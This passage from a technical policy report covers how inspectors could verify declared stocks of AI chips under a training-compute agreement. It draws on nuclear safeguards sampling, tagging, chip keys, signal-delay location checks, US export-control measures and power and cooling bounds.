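Raising the limit tenfold cuts the work about tenfold. At a limit of 10²⁶, inspectors would need to make so few checks that travel and access would take longer than the checks. At 10²⁴, sampling is still manageable for one large site but would be a heavy task worldwide. Sampling would also get harder as chips improve, because faster chips lower the significant number while the total stock may keep growing.

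The agreement also has to set the detection probability. In the stock of 100,000, a 50% chance of detecting 320 missing chips takes 217 checks, a 95% chance takes 932 and a 99% chance takes 1,429. Inspectors would also need 1,429 checks for a 90% chance of detecting 160 missing chips. If an agreement halves its significant number to guard against several small violations, as Baker and colleagues suggest, it needs about twice as many checks for the same detection probability.

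The calculation assumes a run of 90 days. A party could instead take 80 chips, a quarter as many, and train for a year. A single sample of 717 would then have only a 44% chance of including a missing chip. But the chips would be missing for four quarters, and if inspectors drew a fresh sample of 717 each quarter, the chance that at least one sample included a missing chip would again be 90%. However, the last of these inspections may come when the run is almost finished. To catch a violation in time to stop it, the verifier must inspect more often or use a smaller significant number.

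### Chips of unequal speed

The IAEA formula assumes that all items hold the same amount. In *Consequences of non-zero item variability on the IAEA's inspection sampling plans*, Norman, Krieger and Burr (2017) point out that real items vary. They model an operator who empties as few items as possible to get a significant quantity. Because fewer items are emptied, inspectors are less likely to find one.

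The same applies to a declaration with several generations of chips. Consider a site with 80,000 H100s and 20,000 B200s, each B200 rated at about 2.3 H100-equivalents. Inspectors who treated every chip as an H100 would check 717 chips and expect a 90% chance of detecting the loss of 320 H100-equivalents. If the party instead took 141 B200s, which have about the same capacity, the chance would fall to 64%. Using the average capacity per chip would raise the sample to 896, but the chance of finding at least one of the 141 B200s missing would be only 72%.

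Inspectors can solve this with stratified sampling. They divide the list into groups of similar items, called strata, and draw a separate sample from each. For each stratum, they calculate how many checks they would need to detect the removal of a whole significant quantity from that stratum alone. At the example site, they would check 574 H100s and 324 B200s. The total of 898 is almost the same as before, but the chance of detection is now about 90% whichever chips the party takes.

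The IAEA manual shows that a party cannot improve its chance of escaping detection by taking a few chips from each stratum. If the whole significant quantity came from one stratum, the inspectors would miss it with probability β. If only a fraction came from that stratum, they would miss that part with probability β raised to that fraction. The fractions add up to one, so multiplying the probabilities for all strata gives β again.

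The manual tests this on a plant with seven strata, using samples of 3 to 475 items. In one scenario, an operator takes 600 kg of uranium from each of the two largest strata and a total of 300 kg from three others. For each of the two largest strata, the inspectors have about a 30% chance of missing the loss, but their chance of missing the losses in all five strata is only 4.4%. Two other ways of dividing the 1,500 kg give 4.9% and 4.3%, so all three results are below the planned 5%.

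The manual also treats inspection as a game in which the operator picks the items least likely to expose the theft and the inspectors choose their samples to limit the operator's best chance. The resulting sample sizes are nearly the same, with the largest being 479 instead of 470. Under this approach, inspectors divide their checks in proportion to the total amount held in each stratum, which for chips means the total capacity. The B200s at the example site are a fifth of the chips but 36% of the capacity, so they receive 36% of the checks.

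Stratifying the sample corrects only for differences that inspectors know about. If the party has listed fast chips as slow ones, they will be in the wrong stratum and the sample there will be too small. *Sample Sizes for Attributes Inspection When Strata are Heterogeneous* (Jaech and Donoho, 1989) examines how inspectors might change the sample size when items in the same stratum differ, but they would still need some idea of how much the items differ. Inspectors therefore need to confirm each sampled chip's model as well as its presence.

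### Whole racks and single chips

The formulas also assume that inspectors pick each chip separately. Choosing a few racks and checking every chip in them would be much more convenient. But this method, called cluster sampling, can greatly reduce the probability of detection, because a party is likely to remove chips by the rack too.

The hall from the attribution example has 1,000 racks with 72 B200s each. Two racks hold 144 chips, just above the significant number of 141. If two racks are missing and inspectors pick 1,167 chips at random from the whole hall, they have slightly more than a 90% chance of picking a missing chip. If they pick 17 racks at random and check all 72 positions in each, they check more chips, 1,224, but have only a 3.4% chance. After they find one chip in a rack, checking the other 71 gives them almost no information about whether two other racks are missing. They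 would have to visit 684 racks for a 90% chance.

The 17-hour count of the whole hall is better than a sample for detecting missing racks, and it can include the trays. A party would therefore leave the racks and tray fronts in place and take the chips from behind them. It could empty 36 of the hall's 18,000 trays, which hold four chips each, or take one chip from each of 141 trays. Emptying whole trays leaves fewer trays with missing chips for inspectors to find. Inspectors would have to open 1,116 trays to have a 90% chance of finding at least one of the 36 empty ones.

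Inspectors of spent nuclear fuel also have to allow for both a few large removals and many small ones. In *Optimal Sampling Plans for Inventory Verification of Spent Fuel Ponds*, Krieger, Aymanns and colleagues (2019) consider a storage pond with 2,500 fuel assemblies. Each assembly contains 2 kg of plutonium in 96 thin fuel rods, called pins. An operator could get 8 kg by taking all the pins from four assemblies or one pin from each of 384. The inspectors have three instruments. The quickest takes an experienced inspector three seconds per assembly but detects a loss only if every pin is gone. Another takes a minute and detects a loss of at least 30% of the pins. The slowest takes seven minutes and can detect a single missing pin.

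The operator's best choice is to take 28 pins from each of 14 assemblies, which stays just below what the one-minute instrument can detect. Krieger and colleagues calculate that for 90% detection, whatever the operator chooses, the inspectors need 379 measurements with the slowest instrument, 543 with the one-minute instrument and 172 with the quickest. The measurements alone take 53 hours, which they call unrealistic. For 50% detection, the time falls to 17 hours.

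Inspectors could count every rack and tray and examine a random sample of the listed chips more closely. How closely they would have to look depends on what a party could put in a chip's place. A visual check would be enough to find an empty socket, but to detect a dummy part with a copied serial number, inspectors would have to test whether it can run a computation.

If inspectors estimated each rack's contents from a measurement such as power draw, measurement error could hide small shortfalls. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* examines a possible remedy for nuclear material, in which inspectors test each item and also add up the differences between reported and measured values for the whole stratum. The sum reveals small falsifications better than the separate tests do. This would not help much with a low training limit, because the 141 missing B200s are 0.2% of the hall and a meter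 that read 1% too high throughout would hide them. As the IAEA notes, repeating a measurement does not reduce such a systematic error.

### Sampling for traces of a training run

Shavit uses sampling to find out whether any of a party's chips took part in a forbidden training run, which is harder than establishing that a chip is present. Each chip's firmware (its built-in software) occasionally saves a snapshot of the model weights (the numbers that training adjusts) from the chip's memory, and the chip records a short digital fingerprint of the snapshot. Inspectors visit a random sample of chips, read the fingerprints and require the party to show which training run produced them. They also check the chips for signs of tampering.

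The number of chips to inspect in each monitoring period is:

s ≥ [ln(1 − p) / ln(1 − (H/(aTC)) × (1 − e^(−f·Tₘ)))] × (Tₘ/T)

The terms are as follows:

- H is the training limit in operations, a is the number of operations that one chip can perform in a day, and T is the length of the run in days. H/(aT) is therefore the smallest number of chips that could complete the run in that time.
- C is the number of chips the party owns. Dividing by C gives the share of the stock that took part, which corresponds to D/N in the earlier formulas.
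- f is the average number of snapshots per chip per day, and Tₘ is the number of days between inspections. The expression 1 − e^(−f·Tₘ) is the chance that a participating chip has saved at least one snapshot in a period, if snapshots occur at random times.
- Tₘ/T spreads the work over the run. If a run lasts for twelve monitoring periods, inspectors have about twelve chances to find one of its chips and need only a twelfth of the checks each time.

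If every participating chip has a snapshot and the run lasts exactly one monitoring period, the formula is the same as the simple approximation for missing chips. Shavit uses one snapshot every ten days on average and inspections every 30 days, so 95% of participating chips would have a snapshot after one period.

The table below shows some of the resulting figures for 90% detection. OpenAI introduced the language model GPT-3 in 2020, and Google introduced PaLM, another language model, in 2022. The other rows are projections for larger versions of Chinchilla, a model from Google's DeepMind. The caption of Shavit's table gives T as 30 days, but the figures correspond to a 365-day run.

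| Training run | Operations | H100s needed for one year | Checks a year, 1,000 chips owned | 100,000 chips owned | 10 million chips owned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 3.1 × 10²³ | 10 | 243 | 24,300 | 2,430,000 |
| PaLM | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 82 | 29 | 2,980 | 299,000 |
| Chinchilla, 280 billion parameters | 9.9 × 10²⁴ | 314 | 7 | 771 | 77,200 |
| Chinchilla, 1 trillion parameters | 1.3 × 10²⁶ | 4,030 | not possible | 60 | 6,020 |

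For PaLM and an owner of 100,000 chips, the calculation starts with 82 participating chips, or 0.08% of the stock. Allowing for the 5% without a snapshot, then dividing 2.3 by the result, gives about 3,000 checks a year, or 245 every 30 days. The entry "not possible" means 1,000 H100s could not complete the run in a year.

The table overstates the guarantee, because the stated probability applies only to runs of at least 2H. A snapshot taken before a run reaches the limit H is not incriminating, since the party could have stopped there. To catch a run of 10²⁴ operations with 90% probability, a verifier would have to set H at 5 × 10²³ and accept twice as many checks.

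Shavit also considers whether a party could avoid detection by using fewer chips for longer. Even if the run takes 100 times as long, the probability of detection falls by less than 5%, because more inspections take place during the run. Shavit proves that using more chips for a shorter time cannot lower the probability either, because the larger number of chips makes up for each one being less likely to have saved a snapshot.

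The chip counts in the table are out of date. Shavit published the table in 2023 and treated 10 million chips as a future world stock, more than five times the 2022 stock. Koopmanschap and Barten's figure of 20.2 million is already twice that. If all 20.2 million were H100s and the limit were 10²⁴ operations, the formula would give about 1.5 million checks a year. The presence check in the earlier table would require about 574,000 a year with quarterly samples. Most of the difference arises because Shavit cautiously assumes that chips run at their full rated speed, so fewer of them are enough for a violation.

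Besides a list and serial numbers, looking for traces requires firmware that the chips' owner cannot replace unnoticed, and many older chips lack the necessary hardware. Shavit's scheme would have to exempt some chips for other work, such as climate modelling, until inspectors can reliably distinguish that work from training, and its guarantee would not cover the exempt chips. Presence checks could begin with existing chips, but they would show only where the chips are.

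### Failed chips and false alarms

In all these plans, one missing chip raises an alarm. The IAEA manual calls this a zero-acceptance plan and uses it because it keeps the sample as small as possible. But a large operator replaces failed chips all the time, and its register may be weeks out of date. If an honest operator of 100,000 chips has replaced 200 of them since last updating its register, a sample of 717 has a 76% chance of including at least one of the replaced chips and raising a false alarm.

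A verifier could respond by tolerating a few missing chips. Suppose 200 chips are normally missing for innocent reasons, and a significant violation would add another 320. Inspectors could make about 3,000 checks and report a violation if they found 11 or more chips missing. This would give them about a 90% chance of detecting the violation and a 4% chance of accusing an honest party. But it takes four times as many checks as tolerating no missing chips, and the verifier must know the normal number of absences beforehand. A party could inflate that number by reporting many failures in the years before it cheats.

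Keeping the small sample and tracing each absence takes less work. *The effectiveness of sampling plans* describes how IAEA inspectors treat a large difference between an item's reported and measured values as an alarm and then investigate its cause. In the example, a sample of 717 would include one or two replaced chips on average. Because broken chips count until someone certifies their destruction, the operator would have to produce these chips from its storeroom or show a certificate of destruction. Even one absence that the operator cannot explain is then much stronger evidence.

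Tracing works only if failed chips are easy to find. Operators would have to keep them on site or send them through a repair centre that inspectors can visit. Otherwise, a party could steadily divert chips and report them as ordinary failures. To detect this, the verifier could compare that party's failure rate with those of other operators using the same chip model.

### Small shares from many parties

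Several parties could also pool their chips. If ten companies have 100,000 chips each, and each contributes 32, they can supply the 320 chips for a prohibited run. A sample of 717 chips at any one company has a 21% chance of including at least one of its 32 missing chips. Shavit considers this especially relevant to international agreements, because a government could force several companies to take part.

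Inspectors can solve this by treating all the companies as one party. If they check 717 chips at each of the ten companies in the same period and evaluate the results together, they again have a 90% chance of finding at least one missing chip. This takes 7,170 checks instead of 717, which is no more than the formula gives for a single stock of a million chips. Visiting one company per quarter would take less work, but it would give the others time to finish the run and put the chips back.

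In an agreement between states, each state should declare all its chips in a single list. Otherwise, a company with 1,000 chips might receive no inspections because it could not break the limit alone. If several states might cooperate, the list has to cover all their chips, which requires more checks. Shavit expects this to be feasible only for limits on the largest training runs. Detecting a run of about 10²⁵ operations anywhere in a world stock of 10 million chips, each three times as fast as an H100, would take about 232,000 checks a year.

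### Samples that the party can predict

These probabilities don't hold if the party knows which chips the inspectors will choose. The list must therefore be final before anyone draws the sample, and neither side should control the draw. For example, each side can write down a secret number and give the other a sealed copy. They then open both copies and use a public formula to turn the sum of the numbers into a list of entries. As long as one side has chosen its number at random, the other cannot steer the result.

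A random sample loses its value if the party learns of it too early. With 320 chips missing from a list of 100,000, a sample of 717 will include only two or three of them on average. If the inspectors send the list of 717 a day ahead, the party can bring back just those two or three and keep training on the other 317 or so elsewhere. Inspectors should therefore reveal each choice only when they are in the hall, and ask to see the chip at once.

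This conflicts with another of Shavit's suggestions, to take the selected chips to a neutral site so that inspectors need not enter the data centre. The party would then have time to substitute another chip after learning which one was selected. Inspectors could reduce this risk by watching the operator remove the chip, but they would have to enter the data centre to do so.

An operator may also want to keep inspectors out of some areas, for instance where a customer does confidential work. If 5% of the chips are off limits and the party knows which 5%, it can take all 320 chips it diverts from that area, and the detection probability falls from 90% to zero. The IAEA lists obstacles to access as a way to conceal a diversion, along with dummy items and material borrowed from other facilities for an inspection. An agreement could let operators cover screens and cables or delay access for a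 short, fixed time, but every chip on the list has to remain open to selection. Shavit would treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as in a financial audit.

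## Unlisted and relocated chips at declared sites

Sampling from a party's list of chips cannot reveal unlisted chips. If a party lists 100,000 chips at a site but has 105,000 there, inspectors could check every entry without learning about the other 5,000.

To find unlisted chips, inspectors need a floor-to-list check, in which they pick chips at the site, read their identities and look these up in the list. In the example, 48 random checks give a 90% chance of picking at least one unlisted chip. If only 320 chips were unlisted, inspectors would need about 720 checks, almost the same number as for 320 missing chips.

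Sampling from the floor is harder than sampling from a list, because inspectors first have to number the positions themselves, by room, rack, tray and slot. They then draw positions at random and read whatever chip they find in each one. If they rely on the operator's floor plan and it omits a storeroom, the chips in that storeroom cannot be selected.

One visit to a rack can serve both checks. A party might send 320 listed chips to a secret building and replace them with 320 unlisted ones to keep the total correct. An inspector who checks a listed chip's position and finds a different chip there has discovered both a missing chip and an unlisted one. But if the unlisted chips are in slots that should be empty, only a floor-to-list check or a count will find them.

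### Why one untagged item can be enough

Inspectors learn little from a count until it is complete. If they find 60,000 chips at one site, they can't tell whether the party has exceeded a cap of 100,000 until they have counted the chips at its other sites. *Minimally Intrusive Verification of Deep Nuclear Warhead Reductions* (DeLand, Glaser and colleagues, 2017) points out that a count of many widely scattered items has to take place at nearly the same time everywhere.

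Fetter and Garwin (1989), in *Using Tags to Monitor Numerical Limits in Arms Control Agreements*, proposed tagging mobile missiles and other weapons that are hard to count. The verifier makes as many tags as the treaty allows weapons, and each permitted weapon gets one. The tags must be hard to copy or transfer. This turns a limit on numbers into a ban on untagged items, so the sighting of a single untagged weapon is evidence of a violation, however many weapons there are elsewhere. Fetter and Garwin consider this much stronger evidence than an estimate above the limit, which might only make people doubt the count.

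An example from missile verification assumes that 100 untagged missiles are hidden in a deployment area. Each inspection covers 1% of the area and has a 20% chance of spotting each missile there. With four inspections a year, the chance of finding at least one untagged missile within two years is 80%, regardless of how many missiles are permitted.

The number of permitted chips affects how hard it is to find an illegal one. Inspectors looking for missiles search an area, whereas inspectors in a data centre have to read the identities of many legal chips to find an illegal one. Tags therefore don't reduce the number of chips inspectors have to sample, but they make a single illegal chip conclusive evidence of a violation, so the verifier no longer has to establish the party's total.

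Tags could also solve the problem of new deliveries. If manufacturers had to enter each chip in the register before shipping it, an operator could no longer claim that an unlisted rack had arrived since the last update. But tagging on this scale would be new. In *Tags*, Fetter and Garwin (1990) discussed tagging for a treaty that might cover more than 140,000 items in 21 countries. The world's stock of frontier AI chips is over 140 times that number.

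Tagging has the same two limits for chips as for weapons. First, tags can't make up for a vague definition of what the agreement covers. An armed man without a tag may be a police officer rather than a soldier, and an untagged gaming card proves nothing unless the agreement covers gaming cards. Second, tags can't reveal a stockpile that inspectors never see, though Fetter and Garwin note that tags make a hidden stockpile more expensive to keep. If inspectors check tags at every declared repair and test facility, a cheater has to build a second set of facilities in secret.

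### Serial numbers, built-in keys and removable parts

DeLand and colleagues list nine requirements that Fetter and Garwin set for a tagging system. Among other things, nobody should be able to copy a tag or move it to another item without detection, false alarms should be rare, and the system should cost no more than a few percent of the price of the tagged items. For a $30,000 H100, 3% would be $900.

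A printed serial number is cheap but easy to copy. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* describes the 2026 indictment of three men affiliated with Super Micro, a server manufacturer, on charges of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. The scheme allegedly used non-working replica servers with manufacturer's labels and serial-number stickers to stand in for equipment already shipped to China. The paper recommends that inspectors check the labels for tampering and test whether the equipment works. It also recommends using serial numbers for screening and confirming a chip's identity with a cryptographic key built into the chip.

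Such a key works as a tag in three steps:

1. The inspector's device sends the chip a new random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key that never leaves the silicon.
3. The device checks the signature against a matching public key in the chip register.

Replaying an earlier answer fails because the number is different each time. A chip is unlisted if its public key is not in the register, even if its printed label looks correct.

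A site could still cheat by having a server forward the question to a listed chip in another building and pass on the answer. Inspectors can prevent this by disconnecting the server from the network during the test. If someone extracts a key, or a government makes a domestic manufacturer build two chips with the same key, each copy will pass when tested alone, so inspectors would have to test both at the same time to expose them. Copied keys are a greater risk here than copied tags are in the scheme for weapons, where the verifier supplies the tags, because chip keys come from the manufacturer. Spare chips also can't be tested this way until someone installs them and switches them on.

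The tag must also be on the right part. Fetter and Garwin explain that a permanent tag on a tank's fender would be of little use, because a party could move the fender from tank to tank to get each one past the inspectors. A tag on the turret would work if the turret is valuable and hard to remove. An AI rack's frame and trays are like the fender, because the party can replace the chips they hold. A key in the silicon that does the calculations is more like a tag on the turret. For older chips without a suitable key, inspectors could glue a tag to the chip package and record the pattern of the glue, but they would have to remove the cooling hardware to read the tag.

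Tags don't have to be perfect if a party needs many forgeries. Suppose 320 of 100,000 listed chips are fakes. If inspectors recognise every fake they check, they need 717 checks for a 90% chance of exposing at least one. If they recognise a fake only half the time, they need about 1,430. The party also cannot know in advance which of its forgeries inspectors will recognise.

### What each type of inspection covers

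Baker describes how a verifier could check chip accounts with methods adapted mainly from nuclear arms control. This illustrates what is feasible and is not a policy proposal. Four types of inspection apply to declared data centres.

| Inspection | What inspectors do | What they can find | What they can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversion detection | Ask to see a random sample of listed chips | Listed chips that are missing | Unlisted chips |
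| Undeclared item | Count chips in server rooms, read some of their identifiers and search areas that supposedly hold no chips | Unlisted chips | Chips in secret rooms, or chips that staff move out of the way |
| Design information verification | Compare the building with its declared layout | Secret rooms and rooms with a false stated purpose | Unlisted chips in known rooms |
| Tampering detection | Examine a random sample of listed chips for altered features | Chips with altered keys or monitoring features | Chips that are not on the list |

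The layout check matters because a useful number of chips takes up little space. Ten racks, each with four eight-chip servers, hold 320 H100s. A party could put them behind a false wall in a large building. Inspectors can compare outside and inside measurements, but staff could build a new room after the inspectors leave. Baker therefore suggests using satellite images and unattended cameras and microphones to detect construction work.

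Baker's hypothetical agreement would also require data-centre chips to stay in production plants, data centres, storage facilities or facilities that destroy old chips, except for a limited time in transit. A chip kept in an office would break this rule even if it were on the list.

Baker tentatively considers the whole system highly reliable, with at least five layers of defence against chips at undeclared locations and three against tampering. But the layers are not fully independent. A party that empties a room before inspectors reach it can defeat a count, an identity check and a tampering test all at once.

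### Two sites and one set of chips

Suppose a party lists 10,000 H100s at each of two sites, A and B, 150 kilometres apart. It has taken 320 chips from B for a secret training run. Inspectors visit A on Monday and count 10,000 chips. That night, staff drive 40 servers holding 320 chips from A to B and install them in place of the missing ones. On Tuesday the inspectors count 10,000 chips at B and report a total of 20,000, although the two sites together held only 19,680.

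A party with too many chips could use the same trick in reverse. For example, it could keep 320 unlisted chips at B on Monday and move them to A on Tuesday.

| What the party is hiding | Count at A on Monday | Count at B on Tuesday | Inspectors' total | True total on both days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 320 listed chips are missing | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 19,680 |
| 320 unlisted chips are present | 10,000 | 10,000 | 20,000 | 20,320 |

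Inspectors can solve the problem of the missing chips by checking chips' identities against the register. At B, 320 positions hold chips that the register lists at A, so checking 72 positions at random gives a 90% chance of finding a discrepancy. The checks need to rely on keys built into the chips, which staff couldn't change, rather than on printed labels, which they could change overnight.

Neither identity checks nor tags help with the other version, because the unlisted chips are never at the site being inspected. The verifier has to inspect both sites at once, or else prevent or detect the move between them.

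Two teams could inspect A and B on the same day, but a party with 50 sites would require 50 teams. The verifier could instead inspect a few randomly chosen sites simultaneously and without notice. If the unlisted chips are at one of ten sites and inspectors visit two, they have a 20% chance of choosing the right site. After ten such rounds, there is an 89% chance that they have visited a site while the chips were there, though they would still have to find the chips.

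### Stopping or noticing the move

Short notice leaves the party less time to move chips before an inspection, but hiding unlisted chips is quicker than covering up missing ones. Staff only have to get unlisted chips off the site, while covering up missing ones means bringing in 40 servers, mounting them and connecting them. A notice period short enough to prevent staff from replacing missing chips may therefore still give them time to remove unlisted ones. Inspectors also need time to travel, and a government that controls its borders will know when they arrive.

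DeLand and colleagues deal with this delay for nuclear warheads by having the site stop or minimise traffic in and out from the moment the verifier announces an inspection until it is over. A data centre could do this more easily than a weapons base, since it can keep computing while no hardware enters or leaves. Repairs would seldom have to wait. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* cites a study of 1,056 A100s and H100s at a US supercomputing centre, where operators replaced about 0.45% of the chips per year. At that rate, a site with 10,000 chips would replace one about every eight days.

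The stand-down is part of a scheme built around the "Buddy Tag", which Sandia National Laboratories first proposed in the early 1990s. The party receives one tag per permitted item and keeps it near the item without attaching it. When inspectors arrive, the party must show as many tags as there are items at the site. Motion sensors in the tags reveal whether anyone brought them in after the inspection was announced. A party with 20,000 tags and 20,320 chips will be short of tags at some site, however it distributes them. The scheme could work for chips without built-in keys, and the operator would not have to let anyone attach a device to its servers.

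The party must not be able to remove the surplus chips after the announcement. DeLand and colleagues did not work out how to monitor the edge of a site, and they warn that this is harder for warheads than for missiles because warheads are smaller. An AI chip on its module is smaller still and fits in a bag. Baker proposes that inspectors watch the exits of rooms they have not yet inspected and examine items that leave the data centre. They would have to search toolboxes, waste bins and crates of broken parts, and someone would have to guard the gate as soon as the announcement is made.

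Inspectors can seal a room or rack they have checked and leave, because a broken seal would show that someone may have opened it since. The method has a long record, and the IAEA checks about 25,000 seals a year, by Baker's figures. But nuclear material can stay sealed in a container for years, while racks need repairs. If chips in the hall of 1,000 racks failed at the rate given above, staff would replace about 324 of its 72,000 chips a year. For chip replacements alone, they would open a sealed rack almost every day, and someone trustworthy would have to reseal it.

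Cameras can watch a door continuously without holding up repairs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* warns that a party could replace the live video with AI-generated footage. It suggests encrypted streams under the auditor's control, cameras authenticated by cryptographic certificates, and overlapping views, so that anyone who interferes with one camera appears on another. A laser scanner could monitor the same area independently. The paper still rates remote video as less effective than in-person inspection.

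When inspectors at B ask for the 320 missing chips, the operator could also say that it has just sent them to A. By the time the inspectors reach A, the operator could claim that the chips are on their way back. Baker suggests a minimum holding period, which would require facilities to keep chips for at least a set time after receiving them so that inspectors have a chance to see them.

The holding period has to be long compared with the time allowed for transport. If a chip may spend seven days in transit and must then stay for 14 days, it can be in transit a third of the time. With a holding period of 90 days, this falls to about 7%. If an owner of 100,000 chips spreads its moves evenly over the year, about 7,200 chips could still be in transit at any time, far more than the 320 needed for a prohibited run. Vehicles would therefore need their own cameras and GPS devices, which Baker also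 proposes. A holding period would not stop a party from moving chips secretly, but it would make a chip's presence at the wrong site a violation in itself.

### Locating chips by signal delay

A verifier could also check where chips are without visiting them. A trusted "landmark" server at a known place sends a random number to a chip, the chip signs it with its built-in key, and the server measures how long the answer takes. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if the answer comes back over fibre within one millisecond, the chip is at most 100 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back.

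The verifier's time limit has to allow for indirect cable routes and the time the chip takes to sign. If the limit is three milliseconds, a chip 300 kilometres away on a direct line could also pass. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* notes that a party could use private high-speed lines to make a chip seem closer than it is. The party could also route signals indirectly to obscure the chip's location, or take control of a landmark server and falsify the times. More landmark servers and a register of each chip's approved location would make such deception harder.

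The method is best at showing that a chip has not gone to a distant country. With a tolerance of three milliseconds, it could not distinguish site A from site B. A server beside each hall could apply a stricter limit, but a tenth of a millisecond corresponds to 10 kilometres, and the time chips take to sign may vary by more than a tenth of a millisecond. Chips in a warehouse or lorry can't respond. The method also can't find unlisted chips, because the server contacts only connected chips that are on its list.

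### Location checks in US export controls

The US has started to use some of these methods to prevent chip smuggling. The September 2026 paper on export verification recommends on-site inspections for high-risk exports, with checks on the serial numbers of a random sample of chips. The results would currently be hard to interpret because BIS has records of what companies have shipped, but not of what is now at each site. Only data centres with a special authorisation have to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. At other sites, an inspector who found an unfamiliar chip might have no current list to compare it with.

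The paper also proposes random return requests. BIS would choose a serial number from a central register and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send the chip to a nearby US embassy, consulate or commercial office. This could reveal that a chip has left the country. But a chip in a secret hall in the same country could still arrive in time, and BIS would never request an unregistered chip.

Checks that start from chips on the floor can reveal relocated chips even outside a formal inspection. Bloomberg found servers with Nvidia's Blackwell chips in a Shanghai data centre, and the server manufacturer Gigabyte then confirmed that it had originally shipped them to a customer in Malaysia, according to *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*. Gigabyte's shipping records connected the servers to their first buyer only after someone had found them.

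On 30 November 2026, Nvidia announced it would require "neoclouds" (companies that specialise in renting out AI chips) outside the US to use its Fleet Intelligence software. The software lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits. It covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, or roughly 0.5% of the world's frontier stock. Nvidia also said it would keep visiting customers after shipment to check that its products are where they should be. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* reports that the company has not disclosed how it will enforce the requirement or what penalties customers face.

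Nvidia's introduction to Fleet Intelligence describes a program that operators install on their servers to collect data about the chips. Once a day or on request, the program also has the chips sign a report on their own condition, which Nvidia checks. These signed reports work only on the Blackwell and newer Vera Rubin generations, not on the H100. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia develops software-based tracking for AI GPUs to quash smuggling concerns* cites a Reuters report that the software can also estimate location from signal delays. PC Guide's *Nvidia can now track the location of AI GPUs* compares its accuracy to locating a computer by its IP address, which would not be enough to tell neighbouring sites apart.

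When the program is used to check declared capacity, its main weakness is that the operator decides where to install it. An operator that wanted to hide a server would not install the program there, and the daily reports on all the other chips would still be correct. Inspectors could close this gap by identifying chips on the data center floor and checking whether each one appears in Nvidia's records.

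Congress may soon require some form of checking. The Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would have the Commerce Department require a way to detect whether exported AI chips have gone to prohibited destinations. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026, calling its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". Bill Foster, a cosponsor, says Nvidia representatives privately told him that the company could implement them. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) adds that the representatives put nothing in writing and that Nvidia did not respond to requests for confirmation.

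By 11 November 2026, the Senate's version of the annual defence bill included the Act, but the Trump administration had not endorsed it, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). In early December, the last lawmaker whose approval was needed agreed to include it in the final bill, according to unnamed sources cited in Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia*. Congress had not yet passed the bill. Eastland describes the requirement as either location tracking or inventory monitoring, so the Act would not necessarily make signal-delay checks compulsory.

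Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, examined the version of the bill that a House committee passed in March, which listed "periodic" on-site audits or inventories as one of several acceptable ways to meet the requirement. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, objects that periodic audits need not be random or at short notice, so a company could move chips before the auditors arrive. An operator that knew the dates could repeat the exchange between sites A and B at every audit. The Commerce Department could prevent this by requiring unannounced visits to several sites on the same day.

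## Checking a whole site by power, cooling and timed computation

Inspectors can estimate a site's total by counting or sampling individual chips. They can also measure the site as a whole, for example by how much electricity it uses or how fast it finishes a known calculation. Power gives an upper bound, because a site can't run more chips than it has electricity for, and a timed calculation gives a lower bound, because a site can't finish it that fast without enough chips.

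Checking a cap on capacity requires an upper bound on the site's capacity, since a party breaks the cap by having too much. A lower bound helps detect when listed chips have left the site and may be running elsewhere.

### How many chips a site can power and cool

The upper bound comes from a simple division:

chips running ≤ (grid supply + on-site generation − cooling and losses) / power per chip

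Inspectors can put their own meter on the incoming power lines. For an upper limit on the site's grid power use that holds between visits, they can use the highest load the transformers can carry. On-site generation is easier to miss, because the meter doesn't register generators and solar panels connected behind it. Many data centres have enough backup generators to run the whole site, but running them all the time would require regular fuel deliveries, which inspectors could look for. Batteries matter less, since they only return energy they took in earlier.

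Cooling offers a separate check, because nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat. Inspectors can calculate that heat from the cooling water's flow and temperature rise. For example, if the water warms by 10°C in the racks, a flow of about 24 litres per second removes one megawatt. If a hidden generator supplied another 5 megawatts to the racks, the water would have to carry away that much more heat.

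The temperature readings have to be accurate, since an error of half a degree in a 10-degree rise changes the result by 5%. The capacity of the installed cooling plant gives a looser limit than a measurement does, because operators install spare units in case of breakdowns and the same equipment can remove more heat in cold weather.

### How 5% of the load can hide 5,000 chips

Suppose a site draws 100 megawatts. The party lists 80,000 H100s, which account for 80 megawatts at the earlier conversion of one kilowatt per chip, and says cooling and losses take the other 20. If they take only 15, the party has 5 megawatts left for undeclared chips.

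Five megawatts is enough for 5,000 more H100s. Measured by total processing performance (TPP), it would power about 5,800 H100-equivalents in GB200 racks or about 8,800 in GB300 racks. The site's total consumption would match the declaration exactly.

The operator can easily inflate the figure for cooling because it controls the equipment. Cooling takes less power in winter, so a party could report its summer figure all year. Inspectors could meter the racks separately from the cooling plant, but they would also have to trace the cables, because the party could connect undeclared racks to a supply labelled as cooling.

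How much slack an agreement can tolerate depends on the training limit. The table uses the significant numbers calculated earlier for a 90-day run.

| Training limit (operations) | Significant number of H100s | Power they need | Share of a 100-megawatt site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²⁴ | 320 | 0.32 megawatts | 0.3% |
| 10²⁵ | 3,200 | 3.2 megawatts | 3% |
| 10²⁶ | 32,000 | 32 megawatts | 32% |

Even a rough account of a site's electricity would reveal the extra chips needed to break a training limit of 10²⁶ FLOP. To detect a violation of a 10²⁴ FLOP limit, the combined error in the meter readings, the cooling figure and the power per chip would have to stay below 0.3%. Newer chips make this slightly harder, because 320 H100-equivalents in GB200 racks need only about 0.27 megawatts.

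### Different amounts of work for the same power

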